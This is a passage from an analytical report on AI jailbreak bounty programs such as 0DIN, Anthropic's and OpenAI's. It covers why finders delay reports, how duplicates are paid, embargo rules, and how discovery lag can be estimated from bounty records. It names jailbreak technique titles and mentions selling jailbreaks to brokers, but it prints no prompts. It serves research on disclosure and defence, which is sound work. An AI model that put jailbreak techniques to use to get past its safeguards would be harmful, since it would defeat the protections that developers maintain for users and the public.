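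They also distinguish professional researchers, who earn much of their income from bounties, from incidental finders, who come across a flaw while using a product. Incidental finders need enough money to make the paperwork worthwhile, but larger rewards have little effect on them. The waiting model applies mainly to professionals. Someone who stumbles on a jailbreak while using a chatbot probably can't turn it into a universal one, so a $50,000 reward gives them little reason to delay.

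Google's raise rewarded researchers for choosing more important targets, while the jailbreak bounties reward them for making one technique work more widely. The study therefore supports the claim that finders respond to large rewards, but it doesn't show that they hold back partial results. Developers could test whether they do by asking each successful participant when they first had a partial result, when they first had a universal one, and when they decided to report.

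### Reasons to report elsewhere or not at all

A jailbreak outside a program's scope earns nothing, however early the finder reports it. For Claude models, 0DIN doesn't accept jailbreaks that produce information about illicit substances, and for xAI's Grok models it also excludes copyright violations. A finder with an excluded jailbreak can try to extend it to an accepted topic, which further delays the report, or drop it, which leaves no report date.

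Reliability rules can have a similar effect. OpenAI's public safety bounty covers attacks in which hidden text takes over an AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). Someone whose attack works one time in three must improve it before reporting it. That bounty excludes jailbreaks, but a jailbreak program with a similar threshold would lengthen the delay between finding a jailbreak and reporting it.

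In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list what matters to them when they look for software flaws, had 159 rate the importance of each factor, and interviewed 24. Money was the most important benefit, followed by learning. The study's model implies that a hunter would rank money above legal protection about 62% of the time, so legal protection also matters a great deal. Three interviewees cared mainly about the pay for minor and medium flaws because they thought they were unlikely to find critical ones. In the waiting model, such hunters have a low μ and would report a partial result early.

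More than half of those who rated the factors worked on bounties for less than 10 hours a week. At 10 hours a week, a 30-hour search takes three weeks, so μ is 1/21. If the other inputs stay the same, working part-time lowers the value of waiting to about $29,400 and lengthens the average wait to 12 days.

The hunters' most serious complaint was slow or missing replies, closely followed by disappointing decisions, including rewards lower than they had expected. Both reduce what a finder can expect to gain from reporting now, so the finder could wait longer to report or not report at all.

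Akgul and colleagues were surprised to find that reputation was one of the least important benefits of bug bounty work. Most of the 159 bounty hunters surveyed probably already had public bounty reports, so the result may not apply to people who post jailbreaks on social media. A public post, such as Pliny the Liberator's about Fable 5, brings credit immediately but makes the technique ineligible for a 0DIN bounty. Finders in Anthropic's standing program may say that they took part, but they need Anthropic's agreement to say what they found. 0DIN credits finders in its published reports if they wish.

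Some finders could also sell a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer far more than bounty programs for flaws in ordinary software, though only for a narrow selection of them. A buyer who wants to use a jailbreak needs it to stay secret, so a finder who sells one usually doesn't report it to the developer. Prices for software flaws are a poor guide to jailbreak prices, because a developer can block a jailbreak with a new classifier without waiting for customers to install an update.

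Finders who worry about legal trouble may prefer to remain anonymous, but 0DIN requires government-issued photo identification before it pays. It also excludes people in several countries under US sanctions. Legal worry could also distort the dates finders give. Someone who first succeeded on an ordinary account, before Anthropic accepted them into its program, might instead report the date the jailbreak first worked on the authorized test version. The stated F would then be too late, and the reporting delay would look shorter than it was.

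## How duplicate reports are handled

A finder who withholds a jailbreak to improve it, or to wait for a higher reward, risks being second to report it. The late report is then a duplicate, which is a report that the program judges to describe an already reported flaw. A duplicate may do little to help the program block the jailbreak, but it can be very useful for dating the discovery. It suggests that a second person found the jailbreak, possibly before the first reporter did.

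The date of first use, U, can't be later than the earliest first success among all the finders. If n people report the same jailbreak and each gives a date for F, then:

U ≤ min(F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ)

Each extra date either leaves the limit on U unchanged or moves it earlier. A duplicate without a date for F proves only that its author had the jailbreak by the filing date. That doesn't improve the limit on U, but if the author worked independently, it shows that more than one person could find the jailbreak.

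### Who gets paid for a second report

For flaws of Medium severity or higher, 0DIN splits the bounty among researchers whose reports arrive within seven days of the first. If the reports differ in quality, the researchers split the amount that the weaker report merits, and whoever submitted the better one receives an additional prorated sum. 0DIN's terms don't give a formula for that sum.

For a Low flaw, the first report earns 100% of the bounty, the second 50% and the third 20%. Any later reports earn only shared credit. The terms set no seven-day limit for Low flaws, but a duplicate doesn't qualify if someone has already disclosed the flaw to the vendor or the public. Duplicates can therefore stop earning anything once 0DIN itself notifies the vendor.

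0DIN uses its internal database clock to decide which reports qualify. Its terms don't specify whether the clock starts with the first finder's abstract or with the full report, which could come several days later.

Jailbreaks can fall under either rule. 0DIN generally rates unsafe output from a single prompt as Low, and an attack that takes several turns or works on models from different providers as Medium. Testing a technique on a second company's model may therefore change which duplicate rule applies, as well as the reward.

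Microsoft pays only the first eligible report under its general bounty rules, though it may pay something for a duplicate that adds new information. Stanley (2019), a manager in Microsoft's security response team, announced that the first outside reporter would receive the full award even if Microsoft already knew of the flaw internally. A Microsoft award therefore does not prove that the flaw was new to the company, and the developer notice N may be earlier than the report date R.

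Google also pays the first reporter. *Duplicates*, a guidance page for its bug hunters, describes a case where one report beat another by seconds. Google advises finders to report a flaw as early as possible, even before they can exploit it, and to add the remaining details later. If F is the date of the first working attack, a finder who reports before having one has an R earlier than F, which makes the reporting delay negative.

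Anthropic pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, but its public rules don't define "novel" or explain what happens to duplicates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest reserved its main reward for the first universal jailbreak of any kind, so OpenAI didn't have to decide whether two techniques were the same. A losing report therefore wasn't necessarily a duplicate. The rules of OpenAI's continuing program don't cover duplicates either.

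There is no public record of duplicate reports in these jailbreak programs. Anthropic's confidentiality agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has resolved, and the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest covered all communications, including any message telling a finder that someone else had reported the same jailbreak first. Both companies may keep private records of duplicates, but neither has published a count.

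### Three finders and one bounty

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla independently find the same jailbreak and send 0DIN reports of equal quality. The last three columns show each finder's share of the bounty under 0DIN's two rules and under a rule that pays only the first report.

| Finder | First success (F) | Report (R) | Reporting delay | 0DIN, Medium or higher | 0DIN, Low | First report only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
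| Ana | Day 0 | Day 13 | 13 days | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ben | Day 3 | Day 5 | 2 days | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Carla | Day 10 | Day 11 | 1 day | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Ben's report on day 5 opens the seven-day window, which closes on day 12. Carla qualifies, but Ana misses the window by a day. An analyst who sees only Ben's report, and knows his F, would record a two-day delay and an earliest success on day 3. Carla's report wouldn't change either figure. Only Ana's report shows that somebody had the jailbreak on day 0.

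If 0DIN tells the developer on day 30, the discovery lag is at least 27 days based on Ben's report, and Ana's raises the minimum to 30. The difference is small because Ana waited only 13 days. It would be two months larger if she had found the jailbreak two months earlier.

Ana can't see other people's submissions, so she may file on day 13 without knowing that the window has closed. But a finder who has held a jailbreak for a long time can guess that somebody else has reported it, so the earliest finder often has the least reason to write a report. If rivals report once every 30 days on average, the chance that one did so more than seven days ago is 18% for a finder who has held a jailbreak for 13 days and 83% for one who has held it for 60.

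If the jailbreak were rated Low, Ana could still earn up to $100, as long as the vendor did not already know about it. 0DIN's rules therefore give late finders more reason to report minor jailbreaks than serious ones, although the dates of the serious ones matter more.

### Why first reports make finders look quick

Ben's case illustrates a general bias. A person can become the first reporter by finding a jailbreak early or by reporting it quickly, so first reports overrepresent people who report quickly.

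To see how large the effect can be, suppose that two people find every jailbreak, each at a random time within the same 30 days. One always reports after 2 days and the other after 16. The slow reporter files first only by finding the jailbreak more than 14 days before the quick one, and the chance of that is:

(30 − 14)² / (2 × 30²) ≈ 14%

The quick reporter therefore files 86% of the first reports. The average delay in those reports is about 4 days, compared with 9 days for all finders. In about 36% of cases, the quick reporter files first even though the slow reporter found the jailbreak earlier.

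A seven-day window recovers fewer than half of these hidden earlier discoveries. The slow reporter finds the jailbreak first and files within seven days of the quick one in about 15% of all cases, and finds it first but files after that in about 21%.

In this example, the rules don't make anyone report faster. Paying only the first reporter may shorten delays, but the delays in records of first reports would look short even if it didn't. This bias disappears when only one person finds a jailbreak and grows with the number of finders. Many people find easy jailbreaks, so the people who find them will seem to report most promptly.

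### When two prompts are the same jailbreak

All of this assumes that a program can recognize a duplicate. In ordinary software, two reports usually describe the same flaw if one repair to the code fixes both. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty, saying that model safety problems aren't "individual, discrete bugs" with a direct fix. A new classifier might block twenty unrelated techniques, which would make them all duplicates under the repair test, or it might block one wording but miss paraphrases of it, which would then count as new flaws.

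According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company excluded jailbreaks partly because it is hard to write duplicate rules for them that are consistent with paying the first reporter. Google planned to give researchers grants to study the problem, including how to tell jailbreaks apart.

0DIN publishes a classification of jailbreaks with three levels: broad categories, strategies within them, and specific techniques. It doesn't state in its terms whether it uses these levels to identify duplicates, but if it did, which reports counted as duplicates would depend heavily on the level chosen. The table applies four possible standards for identifying duplicates to the same ten invented reports.

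| Reports match if they share | Distinct jailbreaks | Duplicate reports | Jailbreaks with at least one duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact wording | 10 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| A technique | 6 | 4 | 3 of 6 |
| A strategy | 3 | 7 | 2 of 3 |
| A category | 1 | 9 | 1 of 1 |

The apparent rate of rediscovery among the ten reports depends on how strictly they are matched, ranging from no shared findings under strict matching to one finding shared by all ten under the loosest.

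The choice between loose and strict matching also changes the dates. Suppose a developer learns of a technique in January and blocks the reported wording, and in June somebody gets a new wording to work. Loose matching treats the June report as a duplicate of a jailbreak the developer has known about since January, while strict matching treats it as a new jailbreak with its own U and N. Loose matching suits a study of how long a technique survives in any form, and strict matching is better for measuring how quickly a developer notices a new way past its safeguards. An analyst who mixes the two by taking U from the January jailbreak and N from the June report would find a false lag of at least five months.

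Unreliable jailbreaks are especially hard to match to earlier reports. Google's staff sometimes can't tell whether a report is wrong or describes something that happens about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they stop sooner, they may reject a true duplicate as invalid, and an analyst who collects only reports marked as duplicates would miss it.

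A program might treat a report about a new model as a duplicate because it already has a report of the same technique on an older one. That may be fair for deciding payment, but the analyst still needs a separate entry for the new model.

### Copies that look like independent discoveries

Paying for duplicates also gives people a reason to create them. Under 0DIN's Low rule, a finder with a $500 jailbreak could ask two friends to file copies. The three reports would earn $500, $250 and $100, or $850 in total.

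Under the rule for Medium flaws, all reports of the same flaw split one bounty, so a finder gains nothing by submitting a copy of their own report if no one else has reported the flaw. If one other person has, a copy raises the finder's share of a $2,500 bounty from $1,250 to about $1,667. A careless copy could reduce the finder's payout, because the weakest report determines the amount to be split.

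0DIN's identity check makes it harder to submit copies of a report from a second account, but it doesn't stop friends from submitting them. Copies may still be rare at 0DIN because the payouts are small for anyone who would lose future bounties if caught. Bounties for ordinary software do attract copies. In *Taking Stock*, a study of how often different parties find the same software flaw, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) warn that some people submit one flaw repeatedly under several aliases.

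A program could remove the incentive to file false duplicates by halving the payment for each report whenever another arrives. With a $2,500 bounty, two reports would earn $1,250 each, and three would earn $625 each. A finder with one rival would earn $1,250 in total whether she filed one report or two, and less if she filed three. The rule would also discourage true duplicates, because an honest fifth finder would expect only about $156 and might not bother to report.

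To help date a jailbreak's discovery, a program could instead pay a small fixed sum for a duplicate report, but only if a chat log shows that the submitter got the jailbreak to work before the first report arrived. Ana would qualify, but a friend who received the jailbreak after that report would not. A friend who received it earlier could still cheat, but only if they had used it and saved the log before the first report arrived.

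An undetected copy makes a jailbreak look easier to find than it was. It doesn't change the earliest F unless the filer invents an earlier date. Honest reports can mislead in the same way when the filers share a source. If twenty people see a jailbreak on social media and report it that evening, the program has twenty reports but evidence of only one discovery.

### How the choice of duplicates changes an estimate

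Research on Google's Chrome browser shows how much an estimate can change depending on which duplicates analysts count. Herr and colleagues published the first version of their study in July 2017. They used the bug tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and counted any serious flaw that had a duplicate label or that developers had merged with another. CyberSecPolitics (2017), a security blog, examined these records and found that most came from automated testing systems that had reported the same crash more than once.

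In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier accepted the criticism and gave a lower range. In October the full team published a revised study based on records they had checked by hand.

| Estimate for Chrome | What counts as a duplicate | Flaws with a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, July 2017 | Any merged record or duplicate label | 468 of 3,397 | 13.8% |
| CyberSecPolitics | Only records with a CVE number, an identifier from a public list of flaws | About 45 of 3,397 | 1.3% |
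| Herr and Schneier | Reports from two different parties, in the stable version | Not given | 6% to 9% |
| Herr and colleagues, revised | The same rule, for serious flaws, after a further manual check | 195 of 1,798 | 10.8% |

The highest rate is more than ten times the lowest. The original figure was clearly too high, since repeat reports of the same crash from one machine aren't separate discoveries. But 1.3% is probably too low, because it excludes doubtful duplicates from the numerator but keeps all the original records in the denominator. Requiring a CVE number can also exclude real rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues describe a flaw with no CVE number that two people reported ten days apart in December 2010.

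The two sides also disagreed about how to count flaws found by Google's own testing. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered if both an outsider and Google's automated system found it, because the system is meant to find flaws before attackers do. A Google employee and the system had both found one flaw, which CyberSecPolitics listed as a false positive. An analyst of jailbreaks would face the same choice about whether to count a technique that a developer's automated tests find and an outsider also reports. Such a match is good evidence that others could find the jailbreak.

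The share of flaws reported more than once also depends on the period covered. For Chrome, it was 6.9% one month after the first report and 10.2% after a year. People have little reason to report a flaw again once its repair is public, so a quick repair can make rediscovery look rare. 0DIN's seven-day limit could have a similar effect on serious jailbreaks.

Restricting a dataset to serious flaws may also lower the duplicate rate. The bounty platform Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% of those in the next tier.

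Some duplicates never enter the public record. Two parties found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list of flaws credits only one. People at several organizations also told Herr and colleagues that when outsiders reported flaws that staff had already found, those reports might not be recorded as duplicates.

A record that names two finders may not show whether they worked together. Herr and colleagues had to infer this from how OpenSSL's list joined the names, treating "and" as a collaboration and "&" as two independent discoveries. 0DIN can share credit among several people who report the same flaw rated Low, so an analyst who finds two names on one of its pages would need to check whether they worked together or reported the flaw separately.

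## Embargoes and which reports become public

Outsiders can count duplicates and compare dates only in the reports that a program publishes. Some programs wait for a fix before publishing, and CERT/CC normally publishes after a set number of days. Other programs have finders sign a non-disclosure agreement to keep the details secret. These rules determine which jailbreaks become public and when.

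### The publication terms

| Program | When a report can become public | Must it wait for a fix? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounties | No date given | Not specified |
| Anthropic's paid program for universal jailbreaks | When Anthropic agrees | Yes, and a fix alone isn't enough |
| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | When the finder and Anthropic have agreed on the timing | Depends on what they agree |
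| 0DIN, flaws in models | When 0DIN judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models | Yes |
| 0DIN, flaws in applications | Up to 120 days after 0DIN reaches the vendor | No |
| CERT/CC | Normally 45 days after the report | No |
| Google's AI bounty, which excluded jailbreaks | After reasonable notice to Google | No, but a finder who wants a reward must allow time for one |

OpenAI's 2025 contest for GPT-5 had the broadest secrecy rule. Its NDA covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Participants in the continuing program OpenAI announced in July 2026 also sign an NDA, but the announcement doesn't describe its scope. Neither announcement gives an end date for its NDA, so finders may have to stay silent even after OpenAI has blocked the jailbreak.

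A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but someone who found one under OpenAI's NDA might not be free to warn Google about it. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal implications of an NDA before they report a flaw. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, encourages finders to report separately to every AI company affected, and Anthropic promises never to restrict such reports.

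The same policy is less clear about publication. Finders must not reveal even the existence of a flaw until Anthropic gives them written notice, but Anthropic also supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. A finder who never receives the notice could reasonably read the policy as either allowing or forbidding publication. These rules also may not apply to jailbreaks, because the policy excludes adversarial testing of models and gives a separate email address for jailbreak reports.

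Finders who sign a contract with 0DIN after validation must stay silent until the coordinated publication date. For a flaw in an application built on a model, 0DIN allows up to 120 days if it has reached the vendor, and publishes within 30 days if three attempts over two weeks get no reply. It sets no time limit for flaws in the model itself, which include most jailbreaks. 0DIN decides "in our sole discretion" when such a flaw no longer matters, so a finder could have to stay silent for years.

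Google describes its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". It asks finders for reasonable notice and pays only if they allow time for a fix, but it doesn't try to control which flaws they disclose or how. Google's bounty excluded jailbreaks when it set out this policy, so the policy has probably led to few public jailbreak reports.

CERT/CC introduced its 45-day period for ordinary software on October 9, 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000), and still uses it. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the period runs from the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if a fix requires changes to an established standard. However, CERT/CC tells reporters that the 45 days start when it first tries to contact the vendor. Subtracting 45 days from a publication date could therefore give either the report date R or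 a date close to the developer notice N. For Time Bandit, it gives the day CERT/CC notified OpenAI.

### The case for secrecy and its cost

Anyone can copy a working jailbreak prompt, and using it may take no technical skill. The biology bounties exist because the answers could help someone build a weapon, so publishing a jailbreak that still works could do serious harm. Publication may be dangerous even after a fix. Google has suggested that any given model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and if so, a developer could block the published wording but miss close variants. Even CERT/CC, which generally favors publication, warns that needlessly announcing flaws may not serve public safety when there is no evidence that anyone is exploiting them.

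Secrecy can also reduce safety. Other developers can't test their models against a technique they have never seen, and outside researchers can't check a company's claim that it fixes jailbreaks quickly. CERT/CC argues that without responsible disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they must publish them to force the vendor to act. The public may then learn of a flaw before a fix exists, which secrecy was meant to prevent.

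A published report may not include the prompt. Most records in 0DIN's weekly dataset contain only general information, and Thal describes the part with full prompts and responses as a small, vetted list. Researchers therefore can't rerun most of the published jailbreaks to find out when they stopped working.

The case for secrecy is strong for prompts and answers, but much weaker for dates. Zero Day Initiative's *Upcoming Advisories*, a public list of flaws in ordinary software, shows that a program can publish dates while keeping the details private. It had 719 unpublished cases, each with a case number, the date it was reported to the vendor and a publication deadline. One case was reported on August 7, 2026 and has a deadline of December 5, 120 days later. Attackers would learn from a similar list for jailbreaks that some model had an unfixed weakness, but Anthropic already says publicly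 that it expects people to keep finding jailbreaks. If naming the model seemed too risky, a program could leave out the name.

### How much of 0DIN's catalog is public

0DIN's website displays how many reports are public and how many are hidden. Archived copies of the page show how the two counts changed during 2026.

| Archived page | Public reports | Hidden reports | Share public |
|---|---|---|---|
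| 0DIN, March 15 | 61 | 601 | 9.2% |
| 0DIN, May 6 | 80 | 698 | 10.3% |
| 0DIN, August 24 | 92 | 767 | 10.7% |
| 0DIN, October | 92 | 790 | 10.4% |

The number of hidden reports has since reached at least 796. From March to October the catalog grew by 220 reports, while the number of public reports grew by only 31. The public count was the same in the August and October copies.

The 10% figure is the share of cataloged reports that 0DIN has published so far, not the chance that it will eventually publish a given report. A report added last week counts as hidden even if 0DIN publishes it next year. The catalog also leaves out reports that 0DIN rejected and jailbreaks that nobody submitted, so the public share of all jailbreaks is smaller.

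The public reports may also be less serious than the hidden ones. The May and October copies each show ten sample reports, and 0DIN rated all of them Low. But 0DIN generally gives that rating to unsafe output from a single prompt, so many of the hidden reports could be Low too.

0DIN also has a commercial reason to delay publication, because its customers pay for early access. Some hidden jailbreaks may therefore have stopped working long ago. The counts alone don't distinguish these from jailbreaks that still work.

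### Why long-lived jailbreaks are missing

If a program publishes a jailbreak only after a fix, the public data leave out every jailbreak that still works. Statisticians call this right truncation: a case enters the data only if it ended before the analyst looked. Let X be the number of days from the report to the fix, and D the number of days since the report. If publication follows the fix immediately, a report is public only when:

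X ≤ D

Suppose that a program received 100 reports exactly a year ago. Developers fix half of the jailbreaks after 60 days and the other half after 600. Today D is 365, so the 50 quick fixes are public and the 50 slow ones are not. The average time to a fix in the public data is 60 days, but the true average is:

(50 × 60 + 50 × 600) / 100 = 330 days

Nothing in the 50 public reports would reveal the error. All of them have correct dates, and they agree perfectly with one another.

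Waiting reduces the bias only slowly. In the next table, reports arrive at a steady rate from the day the program opens. As before, developers fix half of the jailbreaks after 60 days and the other half after 600.

| Age of the program | Share of reports public | Average time to a fix in public reports | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 42% | 60 days | 330 days |
| 2 years | 55% | 148 days | 330 days |
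| 5 years | 82% | 281 days | 330 days |

0DIN is a little over two years old and has published about a tenth of its catalog, compared with 55% in the example. Its public reports could understate the time to a fix by even more than in the example if most of the unpublished jailbreaks still work. The bias could be much smaller if 0DIN is instead withholding many of them for its customers.

Truncation can also create a false trend. Suppose the two-part pattern never changes, and an analyst groups the public reports by the year they arrived. Reports from three years ago average 330 days to a fix, while those from exactly a year ago average 60. Developers would seem to have cut the time by 82%, although they were no faster than before.

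Jailbreaks that affect many companies are especially likely to be missing from the public data. 0DIN's rule refers to "mainstream models" in the plural, so one developer's fix may not be enough for 0DIN to publish a report. If three companies block a technique after 30, 60 and 400 days, 0DIN might wait 400 days to publish, which would keep the two quick fixes out of the public data for about a year after they were made.

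Some jailbreaks may never get a fix, and no amount of waiting would bring those into the data. Google's AI bounty received over 140 reports in its first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. If Google had published only those, the public would have seen about 23 reports. (The bounty excluded jailbreaks, and many of the other reports may not have described real flaws, so the rate for jailbreaks could be very different.)

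These examples measure the time from report to fix, whereas the discovery lag ends when the developer first learns of the jailbreak. Truncation by fix date distorts the discovery lag only if that lag is related to how long a fix takes. The two may well be related, since a jailbreak that looks like ordinary use is probably hard both to notice and to block. Public reports would then make developers look quicker to notice jailbreaks than they are.

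CERT/CC's 45-day rule largely avoids this problem, because a jailbreak that still works can become public on the same schedule as one that doesn't. But CERT/CC may decline to publish a report for other reasons, based on its scope, its severity and whether CERT/CC can add anything useful.

A list of pending cases, with a report date for each hidden jailbreak, would also help. In the first example, an analyst would know that 50 reports had gone unpublished for 365 days. The analyst still wouldn't know when the fixes would come, but could rule out an average of 60 days.

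### A fix may not last

0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Wiki Framing and Stepwise Escalation" Tactic* has a publication date of August 6, 2025, but its affected models include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, so someone must have added the model later. The technique apparently worked on a new mainstream model after 0DIN had made the report public, so the publication date doesn't reliably show when a jailbreak stopped working.

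Analysts should be equally careful about using these lists to date a first success, because a model's presence on the list doesn't show that the jailbreak worked on it when the report arrived. Another page from 0DIN (2026) has a "Disclosed On" date of July 14, 2025 and lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7. The finder can't have reported a success on the public version in July.

0DIN may also have published its reports under different rules, since it last updated its terms on October 2, 2026, and the public count had already reached 92 in August.

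### How a publication date can pass for a discovery date

The date on a copied report can be very misleading. AVID's copy of 0DIN's report on seven models gives a "Date Reported" of February 19, 2026, but OpenAI released one of those models, o3-mini, on January 31, 2025. A reader who took AVID's date at face value would conclude that the finder could have held a jailbreak for o3-mini for up to 384 days before reporting it.

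0DIN's page for the flaw, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Incremental Table Completion" Tactic*, gives July 3, 2025 as the "Disclosed On" date and February 10, 2026 as the publication date. AVID's date, February 19, 2026, is 231 days after the first and nine days after the second. If July 3 is the day 0DIN received the report, the finder held the jailbreak for at most 153 days before reporting it.

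The same AVID date appears on three other reports with very different histories, all from 0DIN: *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Analyze Data" Tactic*, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Fictional API Detection" Tactic* and *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), which concerns an application flaw.

| AVID number | 0DIN's "Disclosed On" | 0DIN's "Published On" | AVID's "Date Reported" | Days from "Disclosed On" to AVID's date |
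|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0061 | July 3, 2025 | February 10, 2026 | February 19, 2026 | 231 |
| R0119 | March 13, 2025 | July 14, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 343 |
| R0106 | March 13, 2025 | August 1, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 343 |
| R0123 | February 4, 2025 | July 10, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 380 |

In AVID's *Database*, 60 of the 66 entries that appear to come from 0DIN are dated February 19. The next entries, which contain results from an automated scanner, start on February 20, so February 19 is almost certainly the day AVID imported or prepared the 0DIN entries. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a release that added 277 reports at once, including 0DIN's, and a tool that fills in a report automatically from a web address. It doesn't specify whether AVID used that tool for the 0DIN reports.

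The date field doesn't always record an import. The other six 0DIN entries are dated between October 2025 and February 12, 2026, and the ordinary software flaws earlier in the list are dated from September 2024 to April 2025. An analyst should therefore check how many entries share a date before using that date as R.

The dates when 0DIN received these reports are harder to establish, because "Disclosed On" could still mean either R or the day 0DIN told the vendor. 0DIN published the Gemini report 156 days after its "Disclosed On" date, 36 days more than the current terms allow after contact with a vendor. If the date is when the finder submitted the report, validation, the contract and reaching Google could account for the extra 36 days. This slightly favors R, although 0DIN's terms may have been different in 2025.

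Three reports from Mike Takahashi share the "Disclosed On" date of March 13, 2025, but 0DIN published them on three different days. He may have submitted them together, or 0DIN may have notified the vendors about all three at once. 0DIN could settle the question by publishing a definition of "Disclosed On".

### What an embargo leaves intact

An embargo restricts who may see a report, but the program still has the report's timestamps. 0DIN needs the arrival times of hidden reports to apply its seven-day rule for duplicates, and its portal logs each later decision. Anthropic and OpenAI can likewise keep their own records under their NDAs.

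An independent auditor who agreed to the same secrecy could use those records without seeing the prompts. For 0DIN, the auditor would need one row per report, hidden or public, with the arrival date, the date of each attempt to contact a vendor, the date of any reply, and the date 0DIN judged the flaw fixed. Jailbreaks that still work would stay in the data with the last date blank. The auditor could then publish totals and ranges without revealing any technique.

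0DIN's terms let it use all submissions, so it may be able to arrange such an audit without asking each finder, subject to its privacy notice. The auditor should also ask for a log of changes, since some platforms overwrite timestamps. Finders would still have to supply the date their jailbreak first worked, and those under an NDA would need the company's permission to share it.

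## Estimating discovery lag from bounty records

An analyst with a program's internal dates can calculate limits on the discovery lag, even without knowing when anyone first used the jailbreak. Suppose a developer releases a model on day 0, a finder reports a jailbreak to a coordinator on day 40, the coordinator tells the developer on day 58, and the report becomes public on day 200.

Nobody could have used the jailbreak on the public model before day 0, and the finder must have had it working by day 40, so the first use, U, fell between those dates. If the developer first heard of the jailbreak from the coordinator, the notice date, N, is day 58, and the lag is between 18 and 58 days.

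The lower limit rises if the analyst can date the finder's first success, F. If V is the day the developer released the version:

N − F ≤ N − U ≤ N − V

When F is missing, the report date R takes its place in the lower limit.

| What the analyst knows | Latest possible U | N | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and publication dates only | Day 200 | Day 200 or earlier | 0 to 200 days |
| Release, report and notice dates | Day 40 | Day 58 | 18 to 58 days |
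| The same, and the finder's account shows a first success on day 25 | Day 25 | Day 58 | 33 to 58 days |
| The same, and monitoring had already caught the jailbreak on day 50 | Day 25 | Day 50 | 25 to 50 days |

An earlier notice date reduces both limits by the same amount, while an earlier F raises only the lower limit. To reduce the upper limit, the developer needs evidence that the jailbreak could not have worked at first. If the developer replaced a classifier on day 15, and tests show that the old classifier blocked the technique, then U was day 15 or later. With notice on day 58, the lag is at most 43 days.

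The creation time of a draft report can sometimes stand in for F. HackerOne's *Getting Started* documents separate times for a report's creation and submission, which differ only if the finder saved a draft first. For a drafted report, R is the submission time, and the creation time shows when the finder began writing. A draft begun on day 30 would raise the lower limit from 18 to 28 days if the jailbreak already worked by then.

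HackerOne's *Hacker Resources* shows that the platform's public reports also include submission and disclosure times. One software flaw submitted in September 2019 became public 82 days later.

### Matching a report to an account

The date of day 25 in the example comes from account matching, which works as follows:

1. The finder's report names the account and the model version and, if possible, the session in which the jailbreak worked.
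2. The developer retrieves the account's earlier sessions with that version and searches them for the technique, including rough versions of the final prompt.
3. Staff or an automated grader check the answers against the program's standard of success, starting with the oldest.
4. The developer records the date of the oldest session that passes as F.

The developer can then search other customers' sessions for the same technique. If someone else used it on day 12, the lag in the example is at least 46 days. If a search of all traffic since the release finds nothing before day 25, the finder may have been the first to use the technique. But a search for one wording could easily miss a paraphrase.

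Anthropic's standing program is well suited to account matching. Participants must open their developer account with the email alias that HackerOne gives them, so the same address should appear in both companies' records, though HackerOne warns that the alias a program sees may be masked or missing. Participants also agree that Anthropic may indefinitely store the data they submit, including through its products in connection with the program.

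Matching is harder at 0DIN, which encourages finders to use test accounts. A finder may have succeeded on a personal account before opening a test account. The developer would have to do the matching, and 0DIN's terms don't mention giving the developer the finder's account name.

A finder with several accounts may name only one of them. The oldest success on that account is then the latest possible F. The real F may be earlier, in which case the lower limit on the lag is still correct but lower than it could be. The same applies if the finder first succeeded through another company's product that uses the model, because that company may hold the only record linking the session to the finder.

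Practice on a different model is less of a problem. A finder might spend two months developing a technique on a model on her own computer, then succeed on her first try with the developer's model. The logs would give the correct F for the developer's model but leave out the two months of work.

Some software bounties already collect useful details. Salesforce's *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report* asks for the finder's IP address and the date testing began. The address could help a company find sessions on accounts the finder didn't name. The starting date puts an upper limit on the reporting delay, since F can't be earlier than that date. If testing began on day 20, the finder in the example held the jailbreak for at most 20 days. The starting date doesn't limit the discovery lag, because somebody else could have used the jailbreak before day 20.

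### How long the logs last

Account matching is possible only while the developer still has the sessions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives these periods for consumer accounts:

| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| A chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days in back-end storage |
| Prompts and answers in a chat flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
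| Safety classifiers' scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
| Data attached to feedback or a bug report | 5 years |

Anthropic applies the same periods to flagged chats and feedback from organizations' accounts.

Under these rules, records of a finder's failures could last longer than the record of the first success. A failed attempt is more likely to set off a classifier, and Anthropic may then keep it for two years. A successful jailbreak may work because no classifier flags it, and if the user deletes that chat, it is gone within 30 days. The dates of the failures would still help a little, because a long run of flagged attempts that suddenly stops may mean that the finder succeeded or gave up.

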